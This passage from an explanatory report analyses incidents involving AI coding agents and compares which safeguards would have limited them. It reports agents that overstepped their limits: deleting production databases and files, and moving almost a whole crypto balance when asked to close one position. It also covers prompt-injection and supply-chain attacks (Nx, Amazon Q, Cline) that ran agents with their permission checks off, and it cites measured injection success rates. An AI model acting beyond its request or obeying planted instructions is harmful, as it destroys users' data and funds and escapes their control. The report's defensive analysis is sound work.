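Halamish and Tokarev attribute the great majority of the deletions to coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. The collection also includes smaller incidents in which agents did more than they were asked. In one, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved almost the whole balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked token, into another account.

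The article's counts need some caution. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some examples have little to do with an agent's permissions, such as stalled robotaxis or a customer-service chatbot whose records were in a publicly accessible database. Three incidents listed as separate each involved a $47,000 bill, so at least two may be retellings of one story. The article also says PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although the company's founder had confirmed the recovery a month earlier.

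Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. Two months later it was promoting a product called Agent Guardian (Cyera, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III*, 2026). This interest gives the company a reason to define the category broadly, though it doesn't make the cases false.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each session had become safer, and press attention would lead to more of them being reported. They also expect that companies report only a fraction of leaked secrets and badly set permissions. The collection is therefore most useful for showing how harm can occur, and is a poor basis for estimating risk.

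Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. This assumes the person would have recognised the danger and refused, which most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do.

### Attacks through agents that developers had installed

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. The malware looked for coding agents on each developer's machine, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and started them with their permission checks turned off. It prompted them to search for files likely to contain secrets, and it published the collected data on GitHub.

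The malware was running under the developer's account, so its request reached the agent as if the developer had typed it. An agent might still refuse such a request because it looked malicious. But the malware already had the developer's access and could have searched the disk itself, so the agent gave it a flexible way to search but no new permissions. Keeping fewer secrets on the machine would have protected much more than stricter rules for the agent.

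Attackers have also tampered with the agents themselves. In July 2025, someone added an instruction to an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, directing the agent to wipe files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the inserted code kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected. In February 2026, an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated. Shortly before, a researcher had shown that hostile text in a GitHub issue could take over the agent that sorted Cline's incoming issues, and that an attacker could then reach the project's publishing credentials.

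These cases prove that the attack routes exist, but they provide little evidence of how much damage the agents added, because the same malware usually also stole credentials by ordinary means.

### Measured attack rates, old and new

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 attacks hidden in outside material that the tools read while working. The highest success rate for getting a tool to run a malicious command was 84%. This is the figure people quote most often for prompt injection against coding tools, but it is not an average for coding agents. The models and products have changed a great deal since, so the figure is now historical.

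In results from 2026, planted instructions took effect in most of Bouras and colleagues' runs without a permission policy, but almost never against Anthropic's latest models in the Trajectory Labs test. These studies used different attacks, so their results can't be compared with the 84% figure to show a trend.

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000 files with hidden instructions in a year, and each attack has the same chance of succeeding. At 84%, about 840 would work. At the rates Trajectory Labs measured with permission checks off, about 190 would work against GPT-5.6 Sol and about one against Anthropic's latest models. The 1,000 is invented because nobody has published how often working agents come across hostile text. The damage also depends on what the agents can access. One success may be enough to cause serious harm if the agent holds a key to production, while 190 successes against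 agents in empty containers might do little beyond wasting time. A company that can't estimate how many attacks will succeed can still find out what its agents have access to.

### Which limits would have helped

The table covers the four main accidents, the Terraform deletion and the Nx attack. The entries for the agent's authority and the missing limit come from the published accounts, with some interpretation. The last four columns are inferred, because nobody has rerun these incidents with the limit in place, and a blocked agent might have found another route.

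The "credential" column shows whether a narrower key or role would have helped. "Backup" means a copy that the agent couldn't delete.

| Case | Authority held | Missing limit | Credential | Sandbox | Approval gate | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to a database shared by development and the live app | A separate production database | Would have stopped it, but only once the databases were separate | Little help while the agent needed that database | Probably would have stopped it, since Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Would have reduced the risk of permanent loss; rollback worked anyway |
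| Nx, August 2025 | Everything the developer's account could read | Separation between installed packages and secrets | Would have reduced the value of what was stolen | Would have stopped much of it if packages ran with no secrets in reach | Little help, because the malware turned the checks off | No help against theft |
| Amazon, December 2025 | An engineer's role with more access than expected | A narrower role and a second person's approval | Probably would have stopped it | Little help if the job needed access to the cloud service | Probably would have stopped it, if a second engineer had reviewed the deletion | Little help, as the reported harm was downtime |
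| Terraform, reported March 2026 | The right to delete two websites and their snapshots | Protection against deletion | Would have stopped it if the role couldn't delete databases | Little help, because Terraform needed the cloud service | Probably would have stopped it, if Grigorev had read the list of deletions | Would have greatly reduced the harm |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Full access to a live database | A separate test database | Would have stopped it, because a read-only role can't drop tables | Would have stopped it if the production address was blocked | Uncertain, because the command looked like a comparison | Would have reduced the harm; the existing backups were incomplete |
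| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Write access to the live files through junctions | A boundary around the live files | No key was involved, but a separate user account could have stopped it | Would have stopped it if the live files were outside the writable area | Little help, because clearing a test copy looks routine | Would have greatly reduced the harm |
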